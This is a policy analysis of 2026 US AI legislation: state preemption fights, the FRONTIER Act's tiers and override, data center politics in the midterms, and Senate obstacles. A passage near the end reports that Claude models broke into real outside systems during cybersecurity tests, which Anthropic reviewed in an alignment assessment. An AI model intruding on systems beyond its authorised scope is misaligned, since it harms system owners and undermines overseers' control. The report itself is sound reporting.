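Republican governors have objected to losing power over a technology that Congress has not regulated. Seventeen of them, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter opposing the 2025 moratorium. When House leaders revived the idea that November, Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking away the states' authority "a subsidy to Big Tech". He wanted states to be able to protect children, creators' rights, and local supplies of power and water.

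Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former sales manager at Google, clashed with the White House in 2026 over his state AI bill, HB 286. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors were likely to access would also have needed a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

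The December order promised that its legislative proposal would not override state child safety laws. Two months later, the White House rejected a bill that included child protections. It called the bill "unfixable", which suggests that removing the frontier safety provisions would not have been enough, though it may have objected only to those. State lawmakers had reason to wonder how far they could rely on the promised exception.

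Fiefia went on to beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. One primary cannot show that voters cared about AI, but opposing the White House on the issue did not keep him from winning. He also co-chairs a task force of younger state lawmakers who are trying to coordinate their AI bills. In October 2025 he acknowledged that the patchwork of state laws worried people, but said "that's why we're coming together". If states adopted the same definitions and deadlines, they could remove much of the patchwork without Congress, though any of them could later change its law.

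The populist senators object more to weak national rules than to national rules themselves. Hawley would accept a federal standard but wants state child safety laws to survive. Blackburn helped kill the 2025 moratorium, yet her bill's full name includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would combine a duty of care with regular risk assessments. It would give the industry a single set of rules, much stricter than the White House wants.

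### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued in an accompanying article that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

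According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have displaced any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models". This override would have expired three years after enactment. States would have kept general laws, laws on the use or deployment of AI, and common-law remedies, including negligence claims. Keeping those remedies would have let the victims in the example above sue the developer, so on this point the draft protected developers less than the framework would.

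In return, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The sponsors defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to the death or injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers would also have had to hire a federally licensed organization to check their safety plans. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

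State attorneys general could have sued to enforce these federal duties, but for three years they would have been unable to enforce their own states' laws on AI development.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the laws Trahan's office said the draft would displace included AB 2013 and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and either way the states could not have enforced their own versions.

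The sponsors had more reason to use the gentler word for frontier laws, because the draft would have replaced them with similar federal duties. The draft had no close replacement for AB 2013 and would only have had a federal agency test a template for documenting models and their data.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group had already launched ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but argued that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts".

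On 16 June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their fear was reasonable, because the draft depended on the distinction between AI development and use. A company could have argued that complying with almost any state AI law would force it to change its model, and a small state might not have wanted to pay for years of litigation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft.

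### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. They dropped the sections on the workforce and research and kept the core of the frontier safety rules. They also changed which companies the rules cover, how the government enforces them and which state laws they displace.

**Coverage.** The June draft's main duties depended on revenue alone. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish basic safety information when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents. Companies that pass two further thresholds, both measured over the previous three years, have more duties:

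| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organization assess its safeguards continuously |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, likes tying coverage to spending because it spares small companies. The spending test also covers some companies to which the June draft's main duties would not have applied. For example, a laboratory with $300 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending is a large developer under the July bill.

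The two thresholds work less well for a company that spends heavily before it sells anything. A laboratory that spent $4 billion on a frontier model but earned nothing would not count as a large developer, because a large developer must meet both thresholds. It would not have to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its model was.

The bill also lets federal officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would be a problem if better training methods allowed developers to build dangerous models with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

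A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license the outside organizations. The White House had asked Congress not to create a "new federal rulemaking body". The plan involves more regulation than the framework called for, though the sponsors describe the official's powers as narrow and can argue that a new official in an existing department is not a new rulemaking body.

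The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The framework has no comparable provision. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the risk was imminent. A final order would take effect without a judge's approval, though the developer could challenge it in court. A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

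The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, related outside audits, and incident reporting. It would explicitly let states keep their general laws, rules on use and deployment, procurement rules and laws protecting minors.

The exception for minors is especially broad. In other areas, states could regulate the use of AI only if they imposed no duties on developers over how they train, test or release models. The bill does not attach that condition to child protection laws, so a state could require a developer to change its model to protect children.

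The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three laws that the sponsors want to override: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315. The list helps clarify the word "new" in the bill, which is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it was already in force when the sponsors wrote the bill. The summary is evidence against that argument, but judges give a statute's text more weight than its sponsors' explanations.

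The July override takes away much less of the states' power over AI development than the June version, but it has no expiry date. The June version would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Under the July version, if federal rules on catastrophic risk turned out to be too weak, states could not write better ones and would have to wait for Congress to act.

The override also extends further than the federal duties in places. No state could require a safety framework from the laboratory with no revenue, even though the federal government would not require one. The gap is larger for incident reporting, because states could not make developers report safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size, while the federal duty covers only frontier models. The sponsors could fix this by barring states from regulating only those companies that have a matching federal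 duty.

Some critics of the June draft were satisfied, including the consumer group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill. In a later release, Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited the group with prompting the narrower override. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to preemption and to the treatment of whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

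The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations. Those who faced retaliation could have won reinstatement and double back pay. The July bill has no such protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the federal reporting channel would accept submissions from the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore goes too far in arguing that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation, but an employee who used the channel might lose their job. State whistleblower laws might protect these employees, since employee protection is not one of the three subjects closed to the states.

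The commentary also warns that the act would override state laws even though its own rules for developers might not survive a legal challenge. Courts often strike down only the invalid part of a statute. If they struck down those rules but left the override in place, developers would have neither federal nor state rules to follow.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would let more protective state laws stand, which is the most important change for the states. The federal rules on catastrophic risk would become a minimum standard instead of a maximum one.

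A federal floor answers Carson's main objection but removes much of what developers would gain from the bill. A company would have to follow the federal rules and then any stricter ones in California or New York. The strictest state could again set the standard for everyone, which is what Republicans who favor preemption want to prevent. Obernolte and Franklin both presented the July bill as a way to give developers clear or lighter rules, and a floor would make that promise harder to keep.

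Much would depend on how the final text defines "more protective". Congress has used a similar rule for medical privacy since 1996. Federal standards apply everywhere, but state laws that protect patients more strongly remain in force, and regulators had to define "more stringent" to make this work. AI safety would produce harder cases. If federal law gave a developer two weeks to report an incident and a state gave it one day, the state's rule would look more protective, but the company could argue that rushed reports are less accurate and distract its staff from fixing the problem.

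### Three California laws under each proposal

California has a law of each kind at issue. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. When a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires its companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to remind the child to take breaks.

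The table shows which of these laws California could probably keep enforcing. The last column assumes that Trahan's final text changes only the treatment of more protective state laws.

| Law | Framework | June draft | July bill | November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (training data) | Probably not | No, for three years | Probably | Probably |
| SB 53 (frontier safety) | No | No, for three years | Mostly not | Yes, where more protective |
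| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The July rewrite helped AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, the most. Under the framework, California could argue that the summaries only inform the public, but a court would more likely treat the requirement as a rule about how companies develop AI. The July bill overrides disclosure requirements about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk, and a list of datasets usually does not. This matters to authors, who could use the summaries to find out whether a developer had copied their books.

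SB 53 fares worst because it covers the same subjects as the federal bill. Even under the July version, though, California could argue for keeping the law's whistleblower protections. Under the November version, it could also keep any safety duty stricter than its federal counterpart.

The July bill's exception for minors would preserve SB 243. The June draft would probably have spared it too, as a law on how AI is used. Under the framework, SB 243 would survive only if a law written for chatbots counts as one of the "particular laws to protect children". The July bill therefore fits Hawley's position better than the framework he praised at the summit.

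The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override only parts of some state laws. If Utah had passed Fiefia's bill, for example, the act would have overridden its rules on safety plans and incident reports but not those on child protection plans. A state legislature that wanted to keep as much power as possible would have a reason to write more of its AI rules as child protection laws.

### What the Justice Department's lawsuits have achieved

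The administration has challenged state laws without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department's clearest success is still the April 2026 court order blocking Colorado's AI Act. The order spared companies from complying while the case went on, and it may have made other states more cautious. But it came too early in the case to settle whether the law is constitutional.

The Colorado case also poses little threat to most other state AI laws. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, so a ruling on it would not decide whether California may require safety frameworks or Utah may protect minors from chatbots. Obernolte and Trahan were still trying to override the three frontier safety laws by statute in July, three months after the Colorado order.

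The 2023 pork ruling makes these suits harder to win. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is unconstitutional simply because it affects business in other states, and one of the administration's main complaints about state AI laws is similar. The department can still win if a law discriminates against companies from other states, violates free speech rights or conflicts with an existing federal rule, though there is no general federal AI statute for a state law to conflict with.

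The White House's letter to Utah arguably achieved more than a lawsuit could have, because it helped stop a bill from becoming law. But the administration has less influence over Democratic legislatures like California's. Jung argues that the president, Congress and the courts will not displace state AI laws without a compromise between the two parties. If Congress enacted the July bill, a developer challenging California's SB 53 could rely on the federal statute instead of having to prove that the state had violated the Constitution.

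## How do Republicans think AI affects voters?

Trump and his advisers expect voters to welcome the growth, jobs and lead over China that AI brings. Hawley and a small group of allies think many voters blame AI for higher power bills, lost jobs and harm to their families, and will punish politicians who side with the industry.

In 2026 polls, voters were closer to Hawley's description, at least on data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Most voters in the November midterms opposed having one in their community, and so did most Republicans. The party lost both the House and the Senate in that election. Showing that AI caused either loss is much harder, because Trump was unpopular and voters cared more about the cost of living.

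### Who holds each view

Trump has made the optimistic case most loudly. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would welcome a large data center for its jobs and tax payments, both of which he called "enormous", according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that he posted the same month that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Kratsios had made a milder version of the argument at the Axios summit. Trump's warnings about China date back to the 2025 fight over state AI laws.

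Levy reports that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. The jobs argument for data centers is strongest during construction, since a finished center employs few people for its size. It can pay a lot of property tax, unless local officials have waived the tax to attract it.

Hawley told the summit in March that voters would punish Republicans who ignored local worries about data centers. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas took a similar position in July, saying he would "certainly support" local moratoriums on data centers because "people in Kansas are on fire", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley also joined the Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025 to propose that companies report layoffs caused by AI.

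By the autumn, few Republicans were defending data centers in public. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) called Trump "perhaps the only national politician" to speak well of them. But Republican lawmakers' records were more favorable to data centers than their speeches were. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' averages were close on jobs, safety, regulation and national security.

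### What voters told pollsters

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has the clearest result for Republican voters. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports two other polls on local opposition.

| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Americans | An AI data center in their own community | 7 in 10 opposed | Newsweek |
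| Heatmap, August | Americans | A new data center near where they live | About three quarters strongly opposed | Mansoor |
| NBC News, October | Voters | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers | Reason |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Data centers in their communities | About three quarters opposed | Mansoor |
| CBS News exit polls, November | Midterm voters | A data center in their community | Big majorities opposed, including most Republicans | CBS News |
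| CBS News exit polls, November | Midterm voters | Whether data centers were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half | CBS News |

Poll results on data centers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October, 3% of voters named data centers as the country's most important issue, but in November more than half called them a major factor in their vote. Opinion may have shifted a little in between, but the questions also measure different things. Someone worried about her electricity bill would probably answer "the cost of living" if she could name only one issue, but she could also truthfully call data centers a major factor if asked about them. More voters cared about data centers than the first question suggests, though they cared less than the second suggests.

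Most of the other questions were about a data center nearby. People often oppose things near their homes that they would accept elsewhere, such as landfills and prisons. A Republican could oppose a nearby data center and still agree with Trump that the country needs more of them to stay ahead of China. These polls are therefore good evidence that communities mostly do not want data centers, but they don't reliably measure whether voters think AI is good for the economy.

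American television networks have long shared exit polls, so the NBC and CBS results may come from the same interviews. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate polls would be.

The CBS result partly supports each Republican camp. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a data center in their area, as Hawley would have predicted. But they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so Trump's support for data centers did not drive away most of the party's voters.

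### How a data center can raise household bills

Electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centers, according to Reason. A data center can raise other people's bills in two ways.

The first is through the cost of the grid:

1. **New demand.** A large data center might draw 500 megawatts almost around the clock. Over a year that is about as much electricity as 400,000 American homes use.
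2. **Grid investment.** The local utility may need new power lines, substations and perhaps a power plant. Regulators generally let it recover the cost from customers over several decades, plus a return for its investors.
3. **Allocation.** State regulators decide how much of that cost households, ordinary businesses and very large customers each pay. They usually consider how much power each group uses, especially at the busiest hours.

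Suppose the new equipment costs a utility $150 million a year and the utility serves a million households. If regulators charge the whole amount to the data center, households pay nothing extra. If they spread it among all customers, with households covering 40%, each household pays $60 more a year. Households face a greater risk if the data center closes early or never opens, because the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

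Regulators can reduce that risk by making developers pay deposits or commit to minimum payments. Developers often request power in several places before choosing a site. According to a report cited by Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, Texas had requests for 474 gigawatts in September, about five times its record demand. Most of that will never be built.

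The second way is through the wholesale market, where utilities buy power. If demand grows faster than supply, the price goes up for every buyer, including utilities with no data centers of their own. In PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, generators also receive payments for promising to be available. Those payments rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 the next year. Data centers were a major reason, along with plant closures and changes to the auction rules.

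Data centers can also lower electricity bills when a grid has spare capacity, because they help pay for existing lines and plants and leave less for other customers to cover. Gas prices, storm damage and aging equipment also raise bills, so voters may sometimes blame a data center for an increase it did not cause, though this makes little difference to politicians because the voters are angry either way.

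### Four ways to shield households

The framework asks Congress to protect households from higher electricity bills but leaves it to work out who pays. That is awkward for Congress because state regulators set household rates, while federal regulators mainly oversee wholesale power and transmission between states. If Congress dictated how states divide the costs, it would take over a job they have done for about a century.

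The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, which Kratsios cited at the summit, avoids that problem because technology companies made it voluntarily. They can keep their promise to supply or pay for their own power by building new plants to match their demand, which helps households a lot, or by buying power from existing plants, which can still push up the wholesale price for everyone else. The pledge does not bind companies that never made it, and households whose bills go up cannot enforce it.

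Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed something stricter in February, the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act. It would require data centers to have their own power source and, according to Newsweek, to disclose their current and expected use of utilities. Hawley called it "unacceptable" for families to bear the cost of data centers' electricity.

The GRID Act deals with both causes of higher bills, because a data center with its own plant needs few new lines and does not compete for power on the wholesale market. But it also does not help pay for the existing grid, so households in places with spare capacity would lose that contribution. If the plant burns gas, it competes with utilities for fuel, and neighbors still have to live with the noise and pollution. Many of the people opposing data centers are farmers and ranchers worried about water, and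 a different power source does little to address that.

Republicans tried a fourth approach shortly before the election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have protected households and small businesses by making technology companies pay for the generation and grid upgrades their data centers need. Trump said he would sign it, but it failed in the Senate, and Husted's office blamed Democrats. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

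Trump's support for Husted's bill shows that the two Republican camps held similar positions on electricity. Both wanted technology companies to pay. They disagreed mainly about whether to trust the companies' promise to do so, and about how far to restrict companies that broke it.

### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of AI-funded super PACs took part in the elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats,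 according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, mostly in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed federal filings and found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About two fifths of that went on Alex Bores, a Democrat running for a New York City seat who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

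The networks were much more careful in the general election. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The networks may also have preferred safe seats because a donor to a sure winner can count on having an ally in Congress.

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either network lost. The tally is weak evidence that voters were punishing Republicans for taking money from opponents of regulation, because it includes candidates supported by Public First and Republicans were losing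 close races generally.

Estimates of spending on advertisements vary with what people count:

- Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, put the total for data center ads at $173 million.
- Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers.
- Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads on AI and holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and governors' races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message.

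By Newsweek's figure, Democrats and their allies spent considerably more attacking data centers than both AI networks spent on everything. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won the Senate and a House majority that the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) called a "landslide." They also took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

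The best evidence that voters acted on their dislike of data centers comes from 41 local ballot measures that dealt only with that issue. Most proposed bans, pauses or tighter zoning. Reason reports that the side opposed to data centers won 39 of the 41 votes, and Stan reports that it won 40. But campaigners tend to get measures onto the ballot where people are already angry, and the results don't show that these voters would also vote against Republican candidates.

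Some winning candidates credited the issue. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner in Texas since 1986, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers feared for their water. But winning candidates are poor judges of why they won, and Democrats also won the Texas governorship that day, so Tucker may have benefited from broader support for his party.

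Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters, and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. That count does not support the conclusion, which also depends on how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. Newsweek's own averages suggest that many were. The losers also include Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who held closely divided seats, the kind a party loses first in a bad year.

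An exit poll by Hart Research found that Democrats had a 21-point lead among battleground voters on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in the result. Even if the number is right, it may not mean that the issue won Democrats votes, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic would tend to prefer Democrats on data centers as well.

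Some evidence also points against a large effect. Before the election, campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were not working well. Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers then tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason magazine suggests that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats could not stand out by doing the same. Democrats may also have advertised on the issue in more difficult seats, where they would have done worse anyway.

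Two Republicans who tried to side with voters on data centers still lost. Husted had his ratepayer bill, but Sherrod Brown beat him after running an ad that accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a moratorium on data center approvals in September and lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had also promised one. Voters either did not care enough about data centers to reward the two men or did not believe them. Hinojosa had called Abbott's moratorium a "scam" that he would probably lift right after the election, and Texas had lifted it by late November.

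The simplest explanation for the results is that voters were unhappy with Trump and the economy. In early NBC exit polls, voters named the economy as their top issue, 38% approved of Trump, and 43% said they were voting against him (Rhodes, 2026, *Donald Trump Draws 43% Opposition in Midterm Exit Polls*). A president's party usually loses House seats in midterms. Democrats gained about 40 in 2018, when they campaigned on health insurance and few people had heard of data centers. But Republicans kept the Senate in 2018, so 2026 was a worse defeat.

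Data centers and the economy are hard to separate as campaign issues. Andrews's ads accused Graham of caring more about Trump's data centers than about the cost of living. A voter who responded to them might not have known whether Trump, data centers or the cost of living had persuaded her. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, which fits the idea that it mostly gave Democrats a concrete example of rising prices and favors for the rich.

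Researchers could get a better answer by comparing precincts near proposed data centers with similar precincts elsewhere. If Republicans lost more support near the sites, the issue probably moved some votes. On the existing evidence, the issue could well have decided a close race, but Republicans would probably have lost the House even without it.

### Calls for a national moratorium

In the week of 13 November, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and called for a moratorium on data centers. A moratorium would go much further than the GRID Act, which would let companies keep building as long as they had their own power. In March, he had said only that the Democrats' moratorium bill "gets at" a real problem.

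That bill, from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, would ban new construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Solving the problem of power bills would not end the ban, because its sponsors also want protection from AI itself. On 17 November, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected Democrats held a press conference to demand that Congress pass the bill. Democrats were divided too, and Warner had called the idea "idiocy" in March.

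Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has suggested a more practical test for his state, one that developers could meet without waiting for Congress. He would lift a statewide moratorium for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, pollute their surroundings, or rely on secret agreements or sweetheart deals. In July, New York instead paused new data centers for one year, according to Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.

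Most of Hawley's possible allies wanted milder measures than he did. Marshall had talked about local moratoriums, and Husted had talked about making companies pay. Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, agreed with Hawley that consumers should not pay for data centers' infrastructure but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". A national moratorium would stop projects in places with spare power and willing neighbors as well as projects that threatened a town's water supply. A local moratorium would avoid that problem, but developers could move to the next county and still push up wholesale electricity prices in both.

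## What stopped Congress from turning the framework into law?

By 7 December 2026 Congress had not turned the framework into law, and little time was left for the bill Kratsios had hoped for that year. Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. Leading Democrats wanted strong federal safety rules before they would give up state laws, and Trump opposed such rules. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slowing the technology down, and the debate shifted to catastrophic risk, which the framework barely mentions.

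### The votes a bill needed

Senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, and ending it takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so even a bill they all supported needed votes from seven of the 47 Democrats and allied independents.

Each Republican who opposed the bill would have raised the number of Democratic votes it needed by one. Hawley insisted on keeping state child safety laws, and Blackburn wanted a duty of care, so a bill that offered neither could have lost both and needed nine Democrats. If it had also lost Rand Paul by including rules for children that he considered censorship, it would have needed ten, more than a fifth of the Democrats in the Senate.

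Republican leaders could try to win Democratic votes by adding safety rules, but this would help only if it gained more Democrats than it lost Republicans. Democrats wanted major concessions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, had dismissed the framework in March, saying in a statement from his office that it reminded him of the administration's cybersecurity strategy, which he called "short on substance".

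A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but the Speaker largely decides which bills get a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson had welcomed the framework in March, but his later reluctance to legislate mattered a good deal.

### Committees, shortcuts and the veto

The framework covers subjects that Congress divides among many committees. In the Senate, Commerce handles most technology bills, Judiciary handles copyright, and other committees handle energy and job training. A chair can usually stall a bill by declining to hold a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. A bill covering the whole framework would have needed several chairs to cooperate, or party leaders willing to assemble it themselves.

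Cruz ran the most relevant committee and wanted preemption, but he did not claim to have the votes for it. "We'll see where the votes are in Congress," he said, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Republicans did not unite behind Blackburn's long draft either. Trump and Cruz appeared reluctant to support her, partly because House Republicans were working on the same subjects, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

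Leaders can avoid a separate vote on a measure by adding it to a bill that Congress has to pass. Republicans tried this twice in 2025, with the budget bill and the defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts caused an uproar because they offered no meaningful federal standard. The opponents included child safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. Such a varied group is hard to win over, since a concession to one member may do nothing for the others.

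A senator can also ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips both the committees and the 60-vote threshold. Any senator can block the request, as Paul did with KOSA, so senators often use the procedure to make an opponent object in public.

The president can veto any bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override him only with two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump was very unlikely to veto his own framework, but he might well have vetoed a bill that included the safety rules Democrats wanted in exchange for it. Republicans had little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he would reject.

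### How catastrophic risk became the main subject

In March the White House asked Congress to do almost nothing about the most capable models beyond making sure that national security agencies could understand them. A few days before Obernolte and Trahan released their House draft on 4 June, Trump went a little further on his own by signing an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported.

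Under Executive Order 14409, companies may give the government certain models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The Commerce Department manages the reviews. By October, the reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

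The order gave the government a way to examine models without waiting for Congress, but it relied on companies to volunteer. It was also hard for outsiders to judge. On 4 August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A month later, the White House had settled how it would review models but had not published the procedure (Curi, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, 2026).

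Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. They asked for a vote on their own testing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

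In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared the companies' products could threaten human existence. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division also called for a slower race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must "pace the frontier".

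Some Republicans took the warnings seriously. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", though he wanted the industry to lead in writing rules. But several senators told Roll Call that Senate Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

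The warnings did not persuade Trump, who posted on 14 September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. His claim about the government's power has some merit, since fraud and hacking laws apply to AI companies. But such laws mostly punish harm after it happens, and the warnings were about harm that might be too large to repair.

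David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried, and Johnson agreed. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the public is no safer if those rivals carry on. Sacks's allies have a better argument, which is that regulation could protect the biggest companies because they can most easily afford to comply. Congress can reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers, as Obernolte and Trahan did.

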